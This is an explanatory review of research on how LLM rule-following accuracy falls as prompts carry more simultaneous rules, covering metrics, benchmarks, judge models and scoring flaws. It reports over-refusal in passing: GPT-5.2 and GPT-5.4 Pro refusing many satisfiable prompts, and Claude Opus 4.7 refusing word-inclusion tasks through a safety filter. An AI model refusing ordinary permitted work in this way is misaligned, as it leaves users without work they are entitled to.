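# Does policy-following accuracy fall as the number of simultaneous rules grows?

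## What does it mean to follow many rules at once?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. Companies that build products on LLMs usually give them standing instructions in ordinary language, covering what the product is for, what it may promise a customer and what it must refuse. These instructions accumulate over time. According to *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, commercial systems must follow dozens or even hundreds of them at once. Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure whether accuracy falls as the list grows, how fast it falls and why.

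An online shop might use a model to handle refund requests under a policy with 200 rules. Most of the rules cover rare situations, such as customs duties, product recalls or orders from business accounts. For a typical request, such as a refund on shoes that arrived two weeks ago, six rules apply. The model must confirm the customer's identity, check that the return window is still open, send the money to the original payment method, deduct the shipping fee, state how long the refund will take, and reply in the customer's language. *LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on models that act through software tools, gives an example with a similar payment rule. A customer wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard, but the refund can go only to the gift card that paid for the order.

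A *rule* is one requirement that an observer can judge as kept or broken. Research papers also call it an instruction or a constraint. A *policy* is an organisation's whole set of rules for a system, including their conditions, exceptions and order of priority. The shop would normally put its policy in the *system prompt*, the standing text that an operator gives a model before a customer writes. The 200 rules in that text are the *stated rules*, and the six that bear on the shoes are the *applicable rules*. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected real system prompts from 50 applications, including the programming assistant Cursor, and paired them with user requests. The resulting texts averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 rules, and the longest had 15,630 words.

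### Two measures of accuracy

Suppose the shop collects m replies, each with n applicable rules. Let sᵢⱼ equal 1 if reply i keeps rule j, and 0 if it breaks it. Then:

per-rule accuracy = (1/mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

all-rules accuracy = (1/m) × Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

Per-rule accuracy is the share of rules kept, counted across all replies. All-rules accuracy is the share of replies that keep every rule that applies. The symbol Π multiplies the scores within a single reply, one for each rule kept and zero for each rule broken, so a single zero makes the whole reply a failure. Ten replies under six rules give 60 judgements. If three of the 60 are failures, per-rule accuracy is 95%. All-rules accuracy is then 70% if the failures fall in three different replies, and 90% if they all fall in one.

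Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, treats all-rules accuracy as the measure that matters in deployment, since a real product needs all its rules followed at once. But under this measure, a clumsy phrase and a refund to the wrong card are equal failures. For this reason, *CFBench* (2024) adds a third score that separates primary from secondary requirements and tolerates some lapses in the secondary ones.

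Suppose the model keeps each rule 99% of the time and failures are independent, meaning that breaking one rule doesn't change the chance of breaking another. The chance of keeping all n rules is then 0.99^n. For the six rules on the shoes, that is 94.1%, so a shop with 1,000 such requests a day would send about 59 replies that break at least one rule. If all 200 rules applied to one request, the model would keep them all only 13.4% of the time, even though no single rule would be harder to follow.

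| Accuracy on each rule | All 6 hold | All 20 hold | All 200 hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 81.9% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 81.8% | 13.4% |
| 95% | 73.5% | 35.8% | under 0.01% |

The assumption that rules fail independently matters more for long lists. With six rules at 99% each, all-rules accuracy must be between 94%, if no two failures occur in the same reply, and 99%, if all six rules always fail together. With 200 rules at 99% each, it can be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

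### The load effect

The table assumes that accuracy on each rule stays fixed as the list grows, but in practice it may drop. The *load effect* is the drop in accuracy on a given rule when other rules are added to the prompt. Say the model follows the payment rule in 99% of replies when it is the only rule in the prompt, and in 97% when the other 199 are included. If accuracy on the other five applicable rules falls by the same amount, the model follows all six in 83.3% of cases instead of 94.1%.

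The shop needs to know whether it is facing multiplication or a load effect. Multiplication involves only the applicable rules, so deleting the 194 rules that don't concern shoes wouldn't help. A load effect can come from any stated rule, so a shorter prompt could help. An experiment that reports only all-rules accuracy can't separate the two, because both lower that number. Researchers can separate them by measuring accuracy on each rule alone, multiplying the results, and comparing the product with all-rules accuracy when the rules appear together. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) did this with up to ten rules in a benchmark called ManyIFEval.

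A fair comparison also has to vary only the number of rules. Harada and colleagues gave models the same writing task at every count. Vasileva drew the details of each rule from fixed ranges (a target length was always 40 to 60 words), shuffled the order of the rules, and checked that large sets did not contain harder rules than small ones. The rules must also be compatible, which is a serious restriction for large sets. With twelve rules, Vasileva's program rejected about 98% of random combinations as impossible to satisfy. Finally, a high score is weak evidence of rule-following if the model would have kept the rules without being told. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding assistants, checks for this by running tasks with the rule withheld.

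Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that even compatible rules usually govern the same piece of text, so each new rule leaves fewer answers that satisfy the others and makes the task itself harder. In a programming test by Harada and colleagues, which Kutomanov uses as an example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when it had five other style rules to follow. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%. It is unclear from these results how much of the drop comes from a limit of the model and how much from the harder combined task. Kutomanov's own experiment avoids this problem by having the model replace particular words in a meaningless text with others, where no two rules involve the same words.

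That design gives a clean count but looks nothing like a refund policy. Still, company rules may be closer to the word swaps than to the style rules, in that following one rule does not make another harder to follow. For example, sending money to the right card does not make it harder to state how long the refund will take.

### From IFEval to tests of rule count

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the field's standard benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring). Each of its 541 prompts adds one to three rules to a simple request. There are 25 types of rule, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, followed 83.6% of the rules overall and followed every rule in 76.9% of the prompts. Because the tasks changed along with the number of rules, IFEval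 could not isolate the effect of adding rules.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) varies the number of constraints. It starts with a plain request, such as recommending five films, and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. In that example, the first constraint is that the films be Chinese and the second that they date from before 1990. GPT-4's all-rules accuracy fell from 84.7% with one constraint to 61.9% with five, while its per-rule accuracy fell from 84.7% to 72.3%. If failures were independent at that per-rule accuracy, only about 20% of responses would have followed all five constraints. The failures must therefore have clustered, with an average of three to four broken constraints per failed response, perhaps because many of the constraints build on one another.

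Five constraints are few compared with the number in a company policy. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, an average of 4.5 each. Later work covered a wider range of rules. IFBench, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes as newer and more challenging than IFEval, has 58 types. Other researchers focused on the number of rules given at once. ManyIFEval uses ten, Vasileva's test uses twelve, and *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* uses 500, each requiring a business report to include a particular word.

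These papers name the two measures inconsistently and sometimes use the same term for both. Zhou and colleagues use "instruction" for a single rule, so their instruction-level accuracy is a per-rule measure. Qi and colleagues use it for the whole prompt, so their instruction success rate is an all-rules measure. The abbreviation CSR usually stands for a per-rule score, but in *CodeIF* (2025), a test of code generation, it means "completely satisfaction rate", the share of problems with every constraint met.

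| Source | Per-rule accuracy | All-rules accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (IFEval) | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| Harada and colleagues (ManyIFEval) | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues (FollowBench) | soft satisfaction rate (SSR) | hard satisfaction rate (HSR) |
| Vasileva | marginal CSR (mCSR) | strict CSR (sCSR) |
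| Qi and colleagues (AgentIF) | constraint success rate (CSR) | instruction success rate (ISR) |
| *CFBench* | constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) | instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) |
| Qin and colleagues (InFoBench) | decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR) | none |
| *CodeIF* | soft satisfaction rate (SSR) | completely satisfaction rate (CSR) |

The per-rule scores also differ in how they average results across prompts with unequal numbers of rules. Qi and colleagues pool the rules from all prompts, while *CFBench* calculates the share of rules followed in each prompt and then averages those shares. If a model follows both rules in one prompt and five of ten in another, pooling gives 58% and averaging by prompt gives 75%.

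### Verifiers and judge models

Every score depends on deciding, for each rule, whether the response kept it. A *verifier* is a program that makes this decision. For a ban on commas, it searches the response for a comma. Verifiers take little compute and always give the same result on the same text, but they make mistakes. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an email must end with a set phrase about liking cake. If a model puts the phrase in bold, the added asterisks make a simple text match fail. They therefore added a loose score, which checks eight versions of each response, some without the formatting marks or without the first or last line, and counts the rule as kept if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's all-rules accuracy from 76.9% to 79.3%. It can also miss real failures, since a response that is too long may pass once its first line is removed.

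No simple program can decide whether a refusal was polite or an explanation complete. For such rules, researchers use a *judge model*, a language model that checks whether a response followed the rule. In a check on 100 cases, Jiang and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 88% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed among themselves (85%). The judge's reliability depended on its prompt. Agreement fell to 79% when the prompt left out how the instruction had grown step by step, and to 67% when it asked only for a general quality score.

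Checking responses against a long list of rules is much like the task under test. Vasileva objects that using a model as the judge is therefore circular, because the judge struggles where the tested models fail most. Harada and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same test with GPT-4o as judge and with verifiers. With five rules, the judge passed 81.5% of responses and the verifiers passed 57.4%. With ten rules, the judge passed 65.7% and the verifiers 21.3%. The judge became more lenient as the number of rules grew, which hid much of the decline that the experiment was meant to detect.

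Several designs limit the problem. Qin and colleagues ask a separate question about each requirement, so a hotel review limited to one sentence gets a "no" if it runs longer. Qi and colleagues combine the two methods for some rules. For example, a model finds the abstract in a response, and code then counts its words. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests the judges by comparing their verdict on each constraint with a reference label of yes, partial or no.

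### Rules that apply only sometimes

Most rules in controlled tests apply to every response, as a ban on commas does. They concern length, format or required words and are easy to verify. Company policies consist largely of *conditional rules*, such as "if the ticket is non-refundable, then offer a voucher". Five of the seven earlier benchmarks that Qi and colleagues compared with their own had no conditional rules, and Harada and colleagues list them among the things their tests leave out.

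In a test with 200 format rules, all 200 apply and enter the multiplication, whereas only six do in the shop. A format test therefore overstates the effect of multiplication for a policy of the same length. It also omits a step, because a model following the policy must first work out which six rules apply. *Test, then Route* (2026) divides a conditional rule into a judgement about the condition and then a choice of action, and finds that the judgement can be located as a separate stage inside a model.

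A model can fail at either part. *RuleArena* (2024) tests models on airline, tax and professional basketball rules. It scores separately whether a model recalled the rules it needed, whether it applied them correctly, and whether it applied irrelevant ones. Models seldom applied irrelevant rules in the airline and tax cases, but in basketball they confused rules that cover the same situation under different conditions. A refund policy with different rules for sale and full-price items has the same structure. In tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-4o followed 58.0% of plainly stated rules and 35.1% of conditional ones. The two groups of rules also differ in content, so the conditions may not explain the whole gap.

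Conditional rules complicate the scoring too. If the shop counted its 194 inapplicable rules as kept, a reply that broke all six applicable ones would still have a per-rule accuracy of 97%. Qi and colleagues avoid this by leaving out any rule whose condition the case does not meet. The judge in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) has a third verdict, "n/a", for the same purpose. The judge then has to decide both whether a rule applies and whether the response kept it, and a broken rule wrongly marked "n/a" drops out of the score.

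## How much accuracy is lost with two to twelve demanding rules?

### One task with up to ten rules

To build ManyIFEval, Harada and colleagues took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and kept 15 of its 25 rule types. They dropped rules that combine badly with others, such as writing in a particular language, and rules that models rarely followed even when given alone. Each task appears ten times, with one to ten compatible rules. One task is to write a blog post about how to sleep well. In the five-rule version, the post must have exactly two bullet points, contain the letter m at least six times, include two placeholders in square brackets, be at least 400 words long, and avoid the words "reason" and "review". GPT-4o's post had at least four bullet points, so the whole response counted as a failure.

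The test covered ten models from 2024 and early 2025. All ten lost all-rules accuracy as the list grew, but per-rule accuracy held up much better in some models than in others. The table shows six of the ten.

| Model | Per-rule, 1 rule | Per-rule, 10 rules | All-rules, 5 rules | All-rules, 10 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 72% | 48% |
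| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 57% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 40% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 8% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B had the same score with one rule. With ten, Claude followed 93% of individual rules, so its all-rules accuracy halved almost entirely because the small chance of breaking each rule compounds across ten rules. Qwen also had a large load effect, meaning that its accuracy on each rule fell as rules were added. A score on one or two rules is therefore a poor guide to performance on ten. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B all scored between 84% and 86% on IFEval, but with ten rules their all-rules accuracy was 21%, 19% and 2%, respectively.

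StyleMBPP applies the same design to 500 short Python problems and up to six style rules, such as indenting with two spaces and including the notice for the MIT open-source licence. As style rules were added, the programs kept passing their functional tests at about the same rate, but all-rules accuracy fell from 93% with one rule to 68% with six for GPT-4o, and from 96% to 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

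Claude's sharp drop in accuracy comes mostly from the 79-character line limit. The licence notice may be the reason. In its usual layout, the notice's longest line has 78 characters, and the two characters that turn it into a Python comment bring it to 80. If so, the drop happened more because these two rules are hard to follow together than because there were many rules. GPT-4o's per-rule accuracy did not fall on this test (93% with one rule, 94% with six).

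### Predicting the decline

A company can't test every combination of its rules, so Harada and colleagues checked whether the number of rules alone predicts all-rules accuracy. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × n

Here p is all-rules accuracy, n is the number of rules, and a and b are constants fitted to a model's results. The average error stayed within ten percentage points on combinations of rules that were not in the fitting data. Fitting took about 500 sample responses for the writing test and 300 for the programming test.

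Extrapolating to longer lists worked less well. A regression fitted on up to nine rules predicted accuracy at ten with an average error of 3 points. When the fitting data stopped at five rules, the error was 15 points and varied widely between models. A company that has tested its prompt with five rules can therefore only roughly predict its accuracy with ten.

These figures also depend on the use of verifiers. In the comparison with GPT-4o as a judge, scores fell 36 points between five rules and ten when verifiers did the scoring, but only 16 when GPT-4o did. The verifier scores in that comparison match GPT-4o's own results on the test, so the model was apparently grading its own responses, and a different judge might have been stricter. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same responses on matters such as tone and audience. Switching judges shifted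 a model's score by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking of the models barely changed.

### Up to twelve rules from a pool of 36

Vasileva's test, called Constraint Saturation Evaluation, goes up to twelve rules and covers 15 models, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.5. A program builds each prompt by drawing a set of rules from 36 types and filling in their details, and it rejects the set if it finds a contradiction. Some rules always conflict, such as one that makes sentences alternate between short and long and one that makes each sentence longer than the last. Others conflict only with certain numbers. For example, six sentences of at least ten words each can't total exactly 50 words. The program also rejects sets that ban a letter found in a required word. It discards about 32% of four-rule sets, 82% of eight-rule sets, and nearly all twelve-rule sets, though about 24 million twelve-rule combinations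 remain.

One sample prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that follows four rules. The essay can't use the letter "e", so it can't name its topic. It must also have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contain no word longer than eight letters, and include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The actual test prompts are a little easier because they ban letters that rank between fifth and fifteenth in frequency in English.

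Averaged over the 15 models, per-rule accuracy with k rules closely follows this curve:

per-rule accuracy = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Vasileva fitted a curve in which each added rule reduces accuracy, the share of individual rules followed, to 92.2% of its previous level. The curve gives 72% accuracy for one rule, 56% for four, 41% for eight and 29% for twelve. It was fitted to results for one to eight rules and predicted those for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The share of responses that followed every rule fell much faster. With eight rules, models followed 40.7% of individual rules, but only 5.7% of responses followed all eight. With twelve rules, 1.4% of responses followed all twelve.

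The smooth average hides large differences between models. The table's last column gives the number of rules at which all-rules accuracy first fell below 50%.

| Model | Per-rule, 1 rule | Per-rule, 4 rules | Per-rule, 8 rules | Per-rule, 12 rules | All-rules below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 rules |
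| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 rules |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 rule |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% accuracy at three rules or fewer. Vasileva's conclusion that reliable rule-following breaks down beyond five or six rules describes only the two strongest models.

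Even 50% is a low standard for a product. For a target of 90%, Vasileva puts GPT-5.5's limit at about six rules. That limit is too high for all-rules accuracy, because GPT-5.5 followed only 85.8% of individual rules when given six, and all-rules accuracy can't exceed per-rule accuracy. With two rules, it followed 96.0% of them, so its all-rules accuracy must have been at least 92%. With three rules, the same reasoning puts all-rules accuracy between 79% and 93%.

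### Which rules fade fastest

Accuracy on some rules barely falls when other rules are added. The following table compares accuracy on a rule alone with its average accuracy across prompts with one to twelve rules.

| Rule | Alone | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the sentences' first letters spell a word | 99% | 50% |
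| Put the sentences' first words in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

Accuracy fell twice as fast on structural rules, which set the number of words, sentences, paragraphs or lines, as on lexical rules, which concern particular words and letters. After structural rules, the fastest decline was on rules about the order or relative length of sentences. Vasileva attributes these differences to how long a model must keep track of something to follow each kind of rule. Including a required word takes one decision, whereas an exact word count depends on every word up to the last.

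To test this explanation, Vasileva gave partial credit for near misses. A response with 48 words instead of the required 50 scores 96%, although it breaks the rule. For the rule that no word may appear twice, models averaged 78.6% in partial credit but fully followed the rule only 28.4% of the time. Compliance tended to decline faster for rules with a wider gap between the two scores, with a correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the rate of decline.

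The ranking may reflect the crowding that Kutomanov describes, in which each new rule leaves fewer acceptable answers, as much as a difficulty in keeping track. Many of the other rules also affect sentence and paragraph counts. A rule about how sentences begin or how long they are can make it harder to write a set number of sentences, while a banned word rarely makes another rule harder to follow.

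The banned-letter rule also fits the explanation poorly. Accuracy on it was 47% alone and 45% with eight or more rules, even though it requires attention throughout the response, has one of the widest gaps, and is among the rules Vasileva lists as fading fastest. Most of the genuine failures occurred in the first fifth of the response, which looks more like a poor start than a gradual loss of attention.

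The ranking also changed between versions of the study. In Vasileva's earlier version, with 30 rule types and 14 models, accuracy fell fastest on relational rules, such as working out the order of several items from pairwise comparisons. In the later version, they rank sixth of eight. The earlier version also reported that accuracy stopped falling at about 16%, but the later average shows no such floor. Accuracy on lexical rules fell slowly in both versions, so that part of the ranking is the safest to rely on.

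### How hard the rules are

Vasileva chose 36 rule types, aiming for ones that models keep between 20% and 80% of the time when given alone, although several ended up near 100%. One requires a text's sentence lengths to form a palindrome, which few companies need. The average model kept a single rule about 72% of the time, whereas the much older GPT-4o kept a single rule 94% of the time on ManyIFEval.

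Vasileva reports that accuracy also collapses on prompts made of easier rules. With one rule, models succeeded on 94% of the easiest third of prompts and 44% of the hardest third. With nine to twelve rules, they succeeded on about 1.5% of each group. But this comparison weakens as the number of rules grows. A set of twelve includes a third of all the rule types, so even the easiest sets of that size are likely to contain some hard rules.

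Accuracy held up better in a test with more ordinary rules. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, to write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts under 1 to 20 rules, such as keeping sentences under 25 words, using a given tone and backing up every claim. The average share of rules followed went up and down between 7 and 15 rules and dropped clearly only above 15, even though the models were older than most of those in Vasileva's test.

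The scoring helps explain the difference. Purpura and colleagues counted a rule as kept if the response satisfied it at least halfway, and they used a judge model to assess the less concrete rules. Nearly every model scored above 99% on several of those, such as having a clear purpose and avoiding contradictions. A model might well keep such rules without being told to, and including them can hide a decline in the others. The paper also reports the average share of rules kept, which falls more slowly than all-rules accuracy.

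### Screening, output limits and scoring errors

Vasileva's test screens out sets of rules that are provably impossible but keeps those that only just fit. For instance, it allows a set that requires exactly 60 words and six sentences of at least ten words each, so every sentence must have exactly ten. Such tight combinations probably become more common as the number of rules grows, which would exaggerate the decline. Screening also favours rules that seldom clash with others, such as a ban on a word. Compliance with that rule falls least, so favouring it would make the decline look smaller. Only 2% of combinations survive screening at twelve rules, so it is hard to know which bias is stronger.

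When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a prompt whose rules could all be met, about half of those failures were refusals. For the Llama models and Grok 4.1, the share was under 1%. A refusal can break most of the rules at once, which helps explain why GPT-5.4 Pro had a lower per-rule accuracy over the whole test (35.6%) than the much older Llama 3.1 70B (44.6%).

The limit on output length also affected the results. Most models in the test could use up to 4,096 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per response, and models that reason at length can run out before they finish an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth under that limit for this reason. It moved up to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384 tokens, but the other models kept the lower limit in the main results. In a follow-up with a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50% at five rules instead of three.

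Claude Opus 4.7's scores were still odd with the larger limit. It followed 78.9% of rules when given one and 84.8% when given three, so something other than the number of rules must have affected the scores.

The verifiers also made errors. They score only the text between two answer markers, but when a model omits the markers, they score the whole response, including any reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers in only 47% of its responses. An audit of the earlier version of the test found mistakes or doubtful calls in about 10% of the recorded failures. In some, the model had written a correct essay and then added a note saying it had avoided the letter "j", which put a "j" in the response. Vasileva has since corrected most of these problems. Other errors favoured the models. On a rule requiring code blocks, 82% of the passes came from empty blocks.

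Refusals and missing markers matter less for GPT-5.5. It used the markers in at least 90% of its responses and refused only 17% of the prompts it failed. Its per-rule accuracy still fell from 98.4% with one rule to 53.0% with twelve. The token limit and tight combinations of rules may account for part of this drop, but GPT-5.5's results are the best evidence that the decline isn't only due to faulty scoring.

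### Newer tests and newer models

To exclude impossible prompts, Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied every rule in at least one of eight attempts. The 1,245 remaining tasks are conversations in which the user introduces one to three format rules at different points, and the final response must follow them all. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

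Most models succeeded about a third as often with three rules as with one. Varying the conversation length from four to ten turns made no detectable difference. These rules are hard even individually, since some models succeeded as little as 16% of the time with just one. One success in eight attempts is a low bar for calling a task possible, and a strong model could still fail such a task most of the time. Xu and colleagues also used different conversations for different numbers of rules, whereas Harada and colleagues repeated the same tasks at every count.

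*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and found much smaller losses. The models write a document from an outline, and most rules apply to only one section. For example, one section of a document about the ice hockey world championships must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The outlines stay the same while the number of rules grows, up to 80 per document. The score is a weighted share of the rules kept, so it is close to per-rule accuracy.

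On short documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 95% with the fewest rules to 92% with the most. Kimi K3's score fell from 97% to 92%, Claude Fable 5's from 92% to 81%, and that of the small model GPT-5 nano from 71% to 47%.

Goldstein and colleagues also directly measured the effect of extra rules by holding the number in one section constant and adding rules to other sections. Each step up in the number of rules elsewhere lowered the section's score by an average of 0.4% for Kimi K3, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. A model was used to judge whether each section had the required content, and its ratings matched those of human reviewers only moderately well, so the small differences between the strongest models may not be real.

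GPT-5.5 was in both this test and Vasileva's. In Vasileva's, it followed 80% of the rules when given eight, but in this test it scored 93% on the short documents with the most rules. One difference is that Vasileva's rules all apply to the same short text. When Goldstein and colleagues applied rules to the whole document, no model scored above 85%, although these documents had far fewer rules in total. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on the documents with fewer of these rules and 72% on those with more, so the extra rules can't explain its low score.

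## How much accuracy is lost with tens, hundreds or thousands of simple rules?

### Up to 500 required words

Much longer lists are possible when each rule asks for one small thing. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a benchmark called IFScale. Each prompt asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 particular words, and each word counts as one rule. The words come from the annual reports American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. After removing near-synonyms, the researchers kept the 500 words that a small language model was least likely to produce.

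A program searches each report for the exact words, and per-rule accuracy is the share it finds. Copying out the list would score 100%, so the researchers repeated a request whenever the response was a bare list, a refusal or a report that a judge model rated incoherent. They tested 20 models, with five runs at each rule count. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
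|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

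Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result at 500 words, and its reports still lacked about 155 of them.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 show *threshold decay*, in which accuracy stays nearly perfect up to 150 required words or more, then falls and varies more from run to run. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show *linear decay*, in which accuracy falls roughly steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout show *exponential decay*, in which accuracy drops steeply at first, then levels off between about 7% and 15%.

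The first two shapes are hard to tell apart in the table. GPT-4.1 lost less than 3 points between 10 and 100 words but 21 points between 100 and 250, so its decline also has a threshold. That decline is steeper than Gemini 2.5 Pro's but otherwise similar.

The third shape, a steep drop that then flattens, appears when a model includes about the same number of words however long the list is. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 of 50 words, 43 of 100, 42 of 250 and 43 of 500. Its response time stayed between 9 and 12 seconds, so it probably wrote a report of about the same length every time, with room for about 40 of the words. Llama 4 Scout included between 23 and 34 words at every count from 50 up. Gemini 2.5 Pro included about 212 of 250 words and 345 of 500, so it followed more rules in total as the list grew, even though its accuracy fell.

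One model, the small reasoning model o4-mini, included fewer words when asked to include 500 than when asked to include 250. Its total fell from about 217 to about 172, and its time per report fell from more than seven minutes to 29 seconds.

An average can also combine very different runs. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 27.7% at 500 words, with a standard deviation of 40 points. With only five runs, this means that one report had nearly all the words and the others had few. The model was evidently able to include nearly all the words but rarely did.

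### Missing words and altered words

The benchmark distinguishes omissions, where a required word does not appear at all, from modifications, where the report contains a related form, such as "strategic" instead of "strategy". With 50 required words, GPT-4o made about twice as many modifications as omissions. With 500, it made 14 omissions for every modification, compared with about 6 for o3 and 35 for Llama 4 Scout. Omissions are more serious for most purposes, since a modified word at least shows that the rule affected the text.

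Most models' reports stayed coherent as the lists of required words grew, but o3's and o4-mini's scores from the judge model fell below 6 out of 10, the level Jaroslawicz and colleagues set for a plausible business report. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Grok 3's reports were of similar length, but the judge model still rated them coherent.

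### The same test in 2026

These results are now out of date. Laurie Voss repeated the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post from Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications. Three of the original models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were still available. With the original prompt and vocabulary, their curves had the same shapes as in the first test. Their scores differed from the originals by less than 3 points on short lists and by up to about 10 points at 500 words.

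Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. It estimates that the limit rose from 200–300 words to about 2,000 in a year, but the four newer models differed widely in where they began to fail and how they failed.

| Model | Accuracy | Main kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | falls from about 750 words; nearly half missing at 2,000 | omits words |
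| Claude Opus 4.7 | about half missing at 5,000 words | refuses, or omits words |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | very high up to 5,000 words | uses up its output on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% up to 5,000 words, with one dip at 4,000 | stops early and explains why |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro failed much as the older models did. Claude Opus 4.7 often returned an error instead of a report. Arize attributes this to a safety filter that reacts to words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" appearing together, which becomes more likely as a random list grows. Removing dangerous words from the vocabulary reduced the refusals but did not end them, so Arize retried the prompts. With the longest lists, the reports that Claude did write still left out many of the listed words.

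When the list exceeded 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes began a report and then stopped, with a message that thousands of exact terms would not fit in a coherent document of practical length. The objection is reasonable, but someone who checked only the opening of the report would miss the failure. Arize counted these unfinished reports as failures but retried Claude's refusals, so refusals affect the two curves differently.

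The evidence for the longest lists is limited. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including trial runs, spread over many list lengths. The dip at 4,000 words could come from a single unfinished report. Lists of more than 500 words also use a different vocabulary, so they extend the original test rather than repeat it. Arize planned a formal paper on the results, but neither that paper nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Nobody seems to have published results for models released since May.

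The result at 500 words is more reliable, because Arize used the original materials and first reproduced the older results. Arize concludes that developers no longer need to keep skills files (written instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task) under about 200 instructions. It acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following instructions in general. Every rule in the test is unconditional and supplies the exact text the model must write. The test therefore shows that a model can use thousands of separate items from one prompt, but not how often it would follow thousands of company rules.

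### Up to 160 mixed rules

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested prompts that ask for a short essay and combine several kinds of rule, with 10 to 160 rules per prompt. Five rules appear in every prompt: a word count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a particular first word, a set closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest require or forbid certain words. Five models each wrote 160 essays for each number of rules, and a program checked whether the essays followed them.

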